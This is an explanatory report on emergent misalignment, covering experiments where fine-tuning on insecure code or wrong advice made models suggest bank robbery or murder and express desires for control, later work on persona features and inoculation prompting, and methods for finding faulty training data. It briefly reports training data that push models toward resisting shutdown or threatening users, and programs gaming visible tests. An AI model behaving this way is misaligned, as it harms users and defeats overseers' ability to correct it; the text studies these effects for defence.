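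The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave them less often after the same training, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the prompt asked for code.

The researchers then varied the training data to find the cause. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two main controls.

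| User's request | Target | Broad misalignment in the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

In the last row, the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class on computer security, and the targets were the same as in the first row. The insecure code therefore can't explain the effect by itself. SFT gives the prompt's tokens no weight in the loss, but changing the prompts still changed what the model learned from the same targets.

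Newer evidence qualifies this result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the legitimate requests and tested it with questions that mentioned preparing materials for a class and a legitimate purpose. It gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with close to zero on the plain questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent. So in at least one model, the legitimate requests limited the misalignment to similar prompts but did not fully prevent it.

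### Wrong advice on cars, health and law

In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used examples closer to factual mistakes than insecure code is. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail.

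Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the incorrect datasets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not, so training on a narrow subject is not enough by itself to cause the misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, the model's first three were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

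Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may partly reflect the scoring, because the grader treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such answers. Safety training made little difference. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on three other sets of bad advice, covering medicine, finance and extreme sports. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them showed the effect. Wang and colleagues report that one with 14 billion parameters had a misalignment rate of 40 per cent, while 99 per cent of its answers were coherent. Larger models generally had higher rates, except in the Gemma family, according to the author replies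 in the Nature paper's *Peer Review File*. A LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect.

The replies also give results from James Chua and colleagues, who trained two models on subtly harmful advice.

| Training data | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Security advice | 14% | 51% |

Training on bad advice can also make a model less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

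### Can these rates be trusted?

One of Nature's referees doubted the size and breadth of the effect. There were only eight main questions, and models gave misaligned answers less often on 48 others that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. On those 48, every model in the original submission except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 per cent of the time or less. The referee also wanted the researchers to compare the LLM judge with human graders.

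Betley and colleagues replied that they wanted to show that the effect exists, not to measure it exactly. They pointed to much higher rates in GPT-4.1 and to worse results on two independent benchmarks. They had also checked that the judge could distinguish a model instructed to be evil from one instructed to be helpful. When they read the answers themselves, they broadly agreed with the judge's scores, though they noted some failures.

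Replications with code have found weaker effects than one would expect from the headlines. Turner and colleagues found that an open Qwen coding model trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones 33 per cent of the time. The high rates in open models came after training on bad advice. Critics point out that this training data is much more like the test, since in both a person asks in plain English what to do. A high rate might therefore show that bad advice spreads from one topic to another, which is less surprising than training on code affecting answers about murder.

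Turner and colleagues consider the step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband large enough to count as a change of behaviour in another subject. They also found that 90 per cent of the misaligned answers from a model trained on extreme sports data were not about sport. The evidence from financial data is weaker because one of the eight test questions is about how to make a quick buck, which is already a financial topic.

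A separate problem is that researchers use different cut-offs for misalignment. They usually have a model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses the same alignment limit but excludes only answers that score below 30 for coherence. A poorly aligned answer with a coherence score from 30 to 50 therefore counts as misaligned only in the second paper.

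A low alignment score may also reflect ignorance or an odd style. One small Qwen model, fine-tuned on customer-support conversations, assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket. That answer is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the training made the model malicious. Another model, trained on fiction, gave a novice diver a rambling, story-like reply, and the usual judge counted that as misaligned too.

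Wang and colleagues addressed much of this criticism with a stricter test. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and they resampled incoherent ones. They used 44 questions and read high-scoring answers from every model they described as misaligned. The effect still appeared, so it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the original judge.

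Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Quanta Magazine contrasts the 40 per cent rate for bad advice with the original study's 5.9 per cent, but these figures come from different models and questions. On the eight selected questions, the original study's rate for GPT-4o was 20 per cent.

### What sort of author would write this?

The leading explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, including experts, satirists and fictional villains. OpenAI suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would behave on other tasks. If the target answers are all harmful, training can lower the loss on every example by making text by a malicious author more likely. Such an author would also write maliciously about money, marriage and human beings, so the model's answers on those subjects change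 too.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters, or personas, inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time.

The most influential feature, named the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several other influential features corresponded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

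This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, because the researchers changed the feature directly. But different data sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. No single feature reproduced any of these mixtures, so the evidence doesn't show that a model contains one complete evil character. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication in models whose weights are public.

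### Why a slip may teach something else

If the persona explanation is right, occasional mistakes and consistently harmful answers should have different effects. Suppose there are three kinds of author. Careful authors make up 97 per cent and give a harmful answer one time in 1,000. Careless authors make up 2.9 per cent and give one one time in 20. Malicious authors make up 0.1 per cent and give one nine times in ten. The table shows which kind of author probably wrote a given set of answers. It uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each kind's share by the chance that an author of that kind would have written those answers.

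| Answers seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| One harmful | 29% | 44% | 27% |
| Three harmful | Almost 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| One harmful, 19 good | 63% | 37% | Almost 0% |

A single bad answer among good ones is probably a slip, but malice becomes the more likely explanation when all three answers are bad. The legitimate-purpose control fits the same calculation, because a careful author would also write insecure code if the user asked for it, so the code reveals almost nothing about its author. The shares are invented and SFT doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but minimising the loss favours a similar shift.

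It may also explain why training on Yu and colleagues' incorrect reasoning traces improved models' mathematics, whereas training on Wang and colleagues' wrong mathematics answers caused misalignment. The traces were a model's attempts to solve the problems, while the wrong answers came from a model told to answer incorrectly. But Yu and colleagues did not test for misalignment, and none of these experiments directly compared accidental and deliberate errors at the same rate. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary human-written data could make a model slightly misaligned, but only when the fine-tuned model had become somewhat incoherent or the original model was already somewhat misaligned.

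### Rival explanations

A sceptical referee for Nature suggested that fine-tuning merely undoes safety training, since earlier research had found that a single internal direction controls much of a model's tendency to refuse. Betley and colleagues answered that complying with a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to a harmless one. Models they trained to comply with harmful requests behaved quite differently from those trained on insecure code. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, which is hard to reconcile with the referee's explanation.

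The referee also argued that the legitimate request might act as a strong contextual cue, without the model inferring anything about intent. Dubiński and colleagues later found that similar wording brought the misalignment back, which gives this idea some support. The two accounts are compatible if a model learns which kind of author to imitate in which context.

Broad changes may also be easier to reach through training than narrow ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no strong case of a model that fitted the bad examples equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They also report that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards. Training and test prompts partly shared the same patterns of internal change.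 Some of the spread may therefore depend on how similarly the model represents two questions, whether or not a persona is involved.

Fine-tuning on harmless but unusual answers can also cause misalignment, which is hard to explain by harm alone. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and saw some misalignment. Popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers hypothesize that the model associates the unusual answers with malice even though they are harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested, partly because research groups have used different models and data.

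### Good answers can hide the problem

Real data sets seldom contain only bad answers. Like Ouyang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75 per cent of the programs were insecure. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when 5 per cent of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero.

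These thresholds depend on the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the standard questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4 per cent even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. They then asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data. The rate was 22.3 per cent when 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code, and the effect was present even with 5 per cent insecure code.

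In another test, they trained models on 6,000 recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. As with the questions beginning "Can I take", a model can lower its loss by relying on a cue that predicts the kind of target answer.

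Later training on good answers can repair much of the damage. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score almost to zero. Training it instead on a similar number of correct health answers lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

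Dubiński and colleagues also nearly eliminated misalignment on the standard questions, using up to 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python-string prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. A developer who tested only with the standard questions would probably miss this small remainder.

### Explaining the bad answer during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad responses in the training data but adds an instruction that explains them. Tan and colleagues placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. This almost eliminated broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviours in the data, such as writing insecure code.

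The slope rule suggests why this works. Suppose a bad answer is a single token with a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.60 with it. The instruction reduces the upward push on the token's score from 0.99 to 0.40, so training changes the model less. Tan and colleagues describe the inoculated data as "less surprising". The legitimate-purpose control may have worked the same way, since a request for insecure code also makes insecure code more likely.

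A simpler experiment shows that the method can be selective. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the model was trained with an instruction to always respond in Spanish, 75 per cent of its later answers to a neutral prompt were in English and in capitals, compared with 2 per cent when it was trained without that instruction. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so the model learned mainly to use capitals.

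In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to more ordinary faults. In one data set, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. Telling the model about this pattern during training preserved most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. In another data set, every program passed the visible test by giving a fixed answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, a model trained only on these programs wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

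The developer must know about the fault beforehand to describe it, so the method is less useful against undiscovered errors. The instruction's wording also matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that produce the fault before training, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that safety-trained models often ignore requests for bad advice, which makes suitable instructions harder to find.

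Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports earlier research finding that training with one fixed prompt can make wanted traits, as well as unwanted ones, depend on that prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction used in training can itself trigger misaligned answers. In the test closest to plain factual error, they trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. When they repeated that instruction in testing, 21.6 per cent of the answers to the eight general questions were misaligned if another model had written the false trivia answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including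 reasoning traces in the training data also reduced the effect in other models but did not eliminate it.

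## How can wrong examples be found and repaired before training?

A developer can't write an inoculation prompt for a fault that nobody has noticed, and reading every example is rarely practical. The specialists who checked machine-written problems took 24 minutes per example, and at that pace 10,000 examples would take 4,000 hours. To make good use of limited time, experts first read a sample to learn where the errors are, then use automatic scores to help choose what to read next.

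### Start with a sample from each source

Suppose a data set has 10,000 examples from three sources, and 500 of them (5 per cent) are wrong, but the developer doesn't know this yet. Experts check 100 random examples from each source.

| Source | Examples | Errors in the sample of 100 | Estimated errors in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from older data sets | 6,000 | 2 | 120 |
| Written by a model | 3,000 | 11 | 330 |
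| Written by people | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |

The estimates add up to 500. Pooling the samples would give an error rate of 6 per cent, because the two smaller sources are overrepresented. The sample is too small for a precise count, though. With two errors in 100, the true rate for the converted examples could be from 0.2 to 7 per cent, or about 15 to 420 errors. The sample is mainly useful for showing that the model-written examples need the most attention.

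In converted data, it makes sense to sample tasks as well as examples, because one bad template can spoil a whole task. If the 6,000 converted examples come from 100 tasks of equal size, and two broken templates caused all 120 errors, reading one example from each task will reveal both. A random sample of 100 examples could easily miss one.

The experts need the evidence for each answer, such as the source document or a program that runs the code. They should also not know which answer someone else prefers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid which example in each pair came from the volunteers' corrected version of Alpaca, and counted an error only if all three annotators agreed after discussing it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had two experts judge disputed labels independently, without seeing either competing label. The experts agreed 76 per cent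 of the time at first and 93 per cent after discussion.

### Compare similar prompts

The next step is to look for prompts that are nearly the same but have different answers. If one answer gives customers 14 days to return a coat and another gives them 30 days to return a jacket, at least one is probably wrong, and both can be checked against the shop's policy. A set of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs, so software has to find the close matches, for instance by counting the uncommon words that two prompts share.

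This check finds only contradictions, so it misses an error that every similar example repeats. It also produces false alarms. Two prompts that differ only in the word "odd" or "even" may need opposite answers, and two responses that suggest different baby names can both be fine.

### Score the remaining examples

Annotation error detection means ranking or flagging training examples by how likely they are to be wrong. Some methods use training dynamics, which are measurements of how a model's predictions change during training. A model usually learns shared patterns before it memorizes exceptions, so a target that conflicts with many others tends to stay at a low probability for longer.

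Weber-Genzel and colleagues adapted four such scores to free text. The one that worked best was the average probability of the target's tokens, with a minus sign so that the most suspicious examples get the highest scores:

score = −(1/E) Σₑ (1/L) Σₗ p(e, l)

E is the number of passes through the data, L is the number of tokens in the target, and p(e, l) is the probability the model gives token l during pass e. For example, a one-token target with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 over three passes scores −0.6. A mismatched target with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3 scores −0.12, so it ranks as more suspicious.

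The researchers tested the scores on examples they knew to be right or wrong. They measured average precision, which is high when the wrong examples are near the top of the ranking. For a random ranking, average precision is about equal to the share of examples that are wrong.

| Data | Errors | Best average precision | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3, the collection used to train T0 | Mostly artificial | 84.3% | 50.0% |
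| Super-Natural Instructions | Natural | 48.1% | 34.9% |
| Alpaca | Natural | 55.4% | 45.1% |

The method did well on artificial errors, such as answers swapped between questions, but was only 10 to 13 percentage points better than chance on natural ones. Results also depended on which model did the scoring. On Super-Natural Instructions, all four scores from the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, were worse than chance. A model with 770 million parameters did best, ahead of one with 3 billion. Averaging over all ten passes through the data worked slightly better than using only the last.

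Some kinds of error were easier to find than others. In Alpaca, average precision was 72.2 per cent for prompts that lacked necessary information (chance was 48.0) and 55.7 per cent for factual and arithmetic errors (chance was 29.8). These figures come from only 13 and 14 faulty examples respectively. The score for stray text was hardly better than chance, but a simple search for phrases such as "No input required" would find much of it.

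Scoring whole tasks instead of individual examples helped with Super-Natural Instructions, where one fault often affected most of a task. Average precision rose to 69.3 per cent, although ranking tasks isn't quite the same as ranking examples.

### Why fluent errors escape

Averaging the model's probabilities over all tokens can hide one wrong figure in a well-written answer. Suppose a target has 40 tokens, and the model gives 39 of them a probability of 0.8 and a wrong number 0.05. The average is 0.78, and it would be 0.80 if the number were as probable as the rest. A correct answer in unusual wording might average 0.6 and look much more suspicious.

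Scoring each example by the lowest token probability in its target would flag wrong numbers, but also rare names. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' tests on P3, this score was within two percentage points of chance for three of the four model sizes.

These scores measure how surprising an answer is to the model, but surprising answers can be true. A model that has read little about Belize may give "Punta Gorda", the correct capital of Toledo District, a probability of 0.02, which puts it near the top of the list of suspected errors. The same model may give "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia, which puts that error near the bottom. Systematic errors are especially hard to find this way because a model learns them early, as it does other patterns.

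### Confident learning

When every example has one of a fixed set of labels, a developer can also estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that starts by splitting the data into parts (four in the paper's experiments). A model trains on three parts and predicts the labels in the fourth, and this repeats until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

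Suppose film reviews are labelled "positive" or "negative". The model's average probability of "positive" is 0.9 for reviews labelled positive, and its average probability of "negative" is 0.7 for reviews labelled negative. These averages become the thresholds. A review labelled positive counts as a probable error if the model gives "negative" a probability of at least 0.7, and a review labelled negative counts as one if the model gives "positive" a probability of at least 0.9. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is overconfident about one label.

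If 720 of 1,000 reviews labelled positive reach the positive threshold, 80 reach the negative one and 200 reach neither, the method estimates that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong (80 of the 800 that reached a threshold), or 100 of the 1,000. The developer can remove either the 80 that reached the negative threshold or the 100 with the lowest probability of being positive, then give the remaining reviews more weight to compensate.

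Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error under certain conditions, even when the model's probabilities are somewhat off. Their main assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. People may mislabel leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but every picture of a leopard must be equally likely to be labeled a jaguar. Real errors often break this assumption because they cluster in difficult examples.

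The method can also expose problems in the list of labels. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile". Since a missile is a projectile, this may be due more to overlapping categories than to mistakes by the annotators.

Confident learning is a poor fit for free text, which has no fixed list of answers. Ten thousand targets may all be different, which leaves no groups of examples to average or count over. A developer can apply the method to a simpler label, such as whether each target refuses or answers, but that label won't reveal a wrong date in the middle of a biography.

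### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model that grades text, can process a whole answer and identify the faulty sentence. Nahum and colleagues used four models, each with four prompts, to check labels in four data sets. Each label recorded whether one text was factually consistent with another, so the judges were given the evidence they needed. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities and compared the result with the original label for 160 examples from each set.

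The experts reviewed the examples where the models disagreed with the original labels, and found that 6 to 21 per cent of all the original labels were wrong, depending on the data set. Judging by the published percentages, a little under half of the disagreements were label errors. When the models' combined confidence was above 95 per cent, more than two-thirds were. But the experts reviewed only disagreements, so they missed any wrong labels that the models agreed with.

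Judges do much worse without evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed three judges the same statements with and without the source text. The judges' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty statements flagged and the share of sound ones passed, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where chance is 0.5. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much didn't close the gap.

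In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the supplied passages didn't say. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

When errors are rare, even the judges with the better scores flag mostly correct examples. Suppose a judge with the source flags 78 per cent of the wrong examples and passes 78 per cent of the correct ones. In the data set of 10,000, it flags 390 wrong examples and 2,090 correct ones, so only 16 per cent of its flags are right. If both rates are 58 per cent, about what the judges managed without the source, only 7 per cent of the flags are right. Flagging examples at random would be right 5 per cent of the time.

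Giving the judge more text doesn't always help it find errors. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of a source kept 98 per cent of its ability to find errors. When they added ten irrelevant documents to the true source, the share of errors it found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each error it reported reduced false alarms.

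If a data set comes without sources, the judge can search for them and leave uncertain cases to people. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, first used examples with known answers to set confidence thresholds that kept the share of wrong verdicts below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20 per cent, an 8-billion-parameter model judging its own answers to one set of factual questions could rule on 7 per cent of them unaided and 82 per cent with web search. When it judged a larger model's answers, it could rule on 22 per cent unaided and 47 per cent with search. With a limit of 5 per cent, it could rule on practically none of either model's answers. A 20 per cent error rate is four times the rate in the example data set, so a developer shouldn't let such a judge overwrite targets automatically.

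Some tests are more encouraging. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a judge correctly judged 92 per cent of short answers and 94 per cent of long ones in a check of 500 separate facts. Splitting an answer into single facts probably makes the judge's task easier.

Giving a judge model the correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often disregard a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training, even when they are told to use it. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in false references, but a correct reference could cause the same problem if the fact has changed since the judge was trained.

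### When the judge makes the same mistake

Developers often use one model to write targets and another to check them, which works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models on over 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

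A judge that makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the target will mark the error as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models similar to them, even after accounting for accuracy.

Adding a second judge may help little if it misses the same errors as the first. Two judges that each miss 30 per cent of errors will both miss only 9 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 30 per cent if they miss the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two made nearly all the same confident errors. More expensive versions did not fix this. A calculator, a database or a person with the right document is more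 likely to catch what the first judge missed.

### Review the highest scores and estimate what remains

Suppose the developer chooses a detector with a recall of 60 per cent, meaning that it flags 60 per cent of all errors, and a precision of 30 per cent, meaning that 30 per cent of the examples it flags are wrong. It flags 300 of the 500 wrong examples and misses the other 200. Those 300 make up 30 per cent of the examples it flags, so it flags 1,000 in total, including 700 correct ones.

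Experts can review 1,000 examples in about 400 hours, a tenth of the time needed for the whole set. They should start with the highest-scoring examples. Once the error rate in a batch is no higher than in the initial random sample, the ranking is no longer helping them find errors.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. This detector flags 60 per cent of wrong examples and about 7 per cent of correct ones. If half the examples were wrong, the same rates would give a precision of 89 per cent instead of 30. Published tests often use data with many errors (35 to 50 per cent in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study), so on ordinary data a much larger share of the examples a detector flags are likely to be correct.

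To estimate how many errors the detector missed, the experts read a random sample of the 9,000 examples it didn't flag. If they find seven errors in 300 examples, the estimate is 2.3 per cent, or 210 errors in all 9,000. With so few found, the true number could be from about 85 to 430. Experts need to take this sample even if the review of the flagged examples went well, because correcting 300 errors there doesn't show how many remain in the rest.

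A developer can also estimate the total from the number of flags. If a detector flags a share f of all examples, and flags errors at a rate t and correct examples at a rate q, then

error rate = (f − q) / (t − q)

Here that is (0.10 − 0.074) / (0.60 − 0.074), or about 5 per cent. When errors are rare, the result is sensitive to small changes in q. If q were 0.09 instead of 0.074, the answer would be 2 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this formula to correct for a judge's errors.

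### Choose a repair

Once the detector has flagged 1,000 examples, the developer can delete them, give them less weight in training, have people correct them, or have a model write new answers. The table shows the effect of each option on the example data set.

| Repair | Examples left | Errors left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every flagged example | 9,000 | 200 (2.2%) | Loses 700 correct examples |
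| Have experts correct the errors they confirm | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) | About 400 hours of expert time |
| Halve the weight of every flagged example | 10,000 | 500, with 3.7% of the total weight | Also weakens 700 correct examples |
| Have a model relabel every flagged example, with 80% accuracy | 10,000 | 400 (4.0%) | Introduces new errors |

Expert correction gives the best data but takes the most work. Deletion is quick and suits examples that nobody can repair, such as a request to describe a missing photograph. Giving an example less weight in training is a compromise for uncertain cases, and REALM's expertise scores similarly reduce the influence of unreliable annotators.

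Automatic relabelling can easily add errors. Since 700 of the 1,000 flagged answers are already correct, a model that relabels them with 70 per cent accuracy leaves the number of errors unchanged, and a less accurate one increases it. With a more precise detector, fewer of the flagged answers would already be correct, so a less accurate model could still reduce errors.

Nahum and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small models on binary labels. Flipping the labels that the judges confidently disputed improved results by up to 4 per cent and worked better than deleting those examples. When they picked examples at random instead, deleting worked better, because flipping mostly made correct labels wrong.

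Repairing free text also requires identifying what was wrong. A relabelling model could make the tweet about 63 rescued bears more cautious without detecting that the article is missing.

### RobustFT

Luo and colleagues combined several of these repairs in RobustFT, which requires no human checking. It works in four steps:

1. The model being trained answers every question twice, once directly and once by reasoning step by step and criticizing its own reasoning.
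2. A checker compares both answers with the original target. If they agree, the example counts as clean.
3. For every other example, the model writes a new answer after seeing a few similar clean examples. A reviewer, also a language model, combines this with the earlier reasoned answer.
4. The method keeps the half of these new answers in which the model is most confident, then fine-tunes the model on them together with the clean examples.

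The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general exam questions (MMLU) and school science questions.

| Test | Wrong targets | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30% | 65.3% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| MMLU | 70% | 65.3% | 37.3% | 67.6% |
| Science | 30% | 82.7% | 70.7% | 84.9% |
| Science | 70% | 82.7% | 47.5% | 84.1% |

Luo and colleagues report that RobustFT scored 81.2 per cent higher than ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU when 70 per cent of the training targets were wrong, a difference of 30.3 percentage points. In these tests it scored only 1.4 to 2.9 points higher than the model before fine-tuning, so most of its benefit came from preventing the damage that wrong targets cause in ordinary fine-tuning.

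Accuracy depended on both the checker and the final selection. On MMLU with 30 per cent wrong targets, it fell to 65.3 per cent without the checker, the same as with no training, and to 65.7 per cent without the selection. Removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. A simpler method in which the model picked out good examples by itself did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

RobustFT also misses errors that the model shares, because it treats agreement with the model as a sign of quality. If the model already gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, an example with that answer passes as clean. A correct target that the model hasn't learned counts as suspect, and the model may replace it with a confident mistake. The method is therefore better suited to preserving what a model has learned than to teaching it new facts.

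### Small sets and lost cases

In 2023, two projects made a strong case for small, carefully chosen data sets. *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on 1,000 hand-picked examples. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tried to automate the selection by having ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5.

Three people compared answers from models trained on the filtered and full sets, using 160 prompts. The model trained on the filtered set won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times. It also did better than one trained on 9,000 random examples, so the improvement didn't come just from using less data.

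Filtering didn't improve every result. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 46.1 per cent when trained on the filtered data and 47.9 per cent when trained on the full data set. The number of good examples also mattered, since training on 9,000 of them gave better results than training on 3,000 or 6,000. Alpaca was unusually flawed, so removing most of it did less harm than removing most of another data set would.

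More recent work still supports selection, with more attention to variety. In *Priority on High-Quality*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose a diverse set of examples, using the pretrained model's response to added noise as a test. Training on this subset gave significantly better results than training on the whole data set. A thousand examples may still be too few for a current model, and developers now use far larger sets for most tasks. Klear-Reasoner's developers didn't filter theirs for wrong answers at all.

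Filtering can also remove too much of a subject that was already rare. Chen and colleagues' filter removed 82 per cent of the Alpaca data overall but 88 per cent of the coding examples, cutting them from 718 to 85. At the overall rate, about 127 would have remained.

A developer can check whether a filter removes too much of any subject, language or source by comparing how much of each survives. If a filter removes 10 per cent of a data set but 60 per cent of its questions about Belize, experts should read those questions before anyone deletes them. The answers may be wrong, or the scoring model may just be unreliable on Belize.

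## How can a data set be linked to the behaviour it produces?

Emergent misalignment shows that reading a data set doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. A developer can try to predict the effects before training, or train the model first and trace any bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of fewer than a hundred data sets with surprising side effects, most of which they had built by hand or found by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search and found 6,575. Each contains about 150 prompts and answers and makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or talking like someone from the nineteenth century. One data set consists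 of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

The team used four search methods and tested each candidate by fine-tuning a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Search method | How it produces a data set |
|---|---|
| Evolution | A language model writes descriptions of possible data sets. The search keeps the best-scoring descriptions, makes small edits and tries again |
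| Reinforcement learning | A model rewrites answers in real training data, and earns more for examples that push the Qwen model further towards the behaviour |
| Phantom transfer | A teacher model with hidden instructions to hold a trait answers ordinary prompts, and filters delete any answer that hints at the trait |
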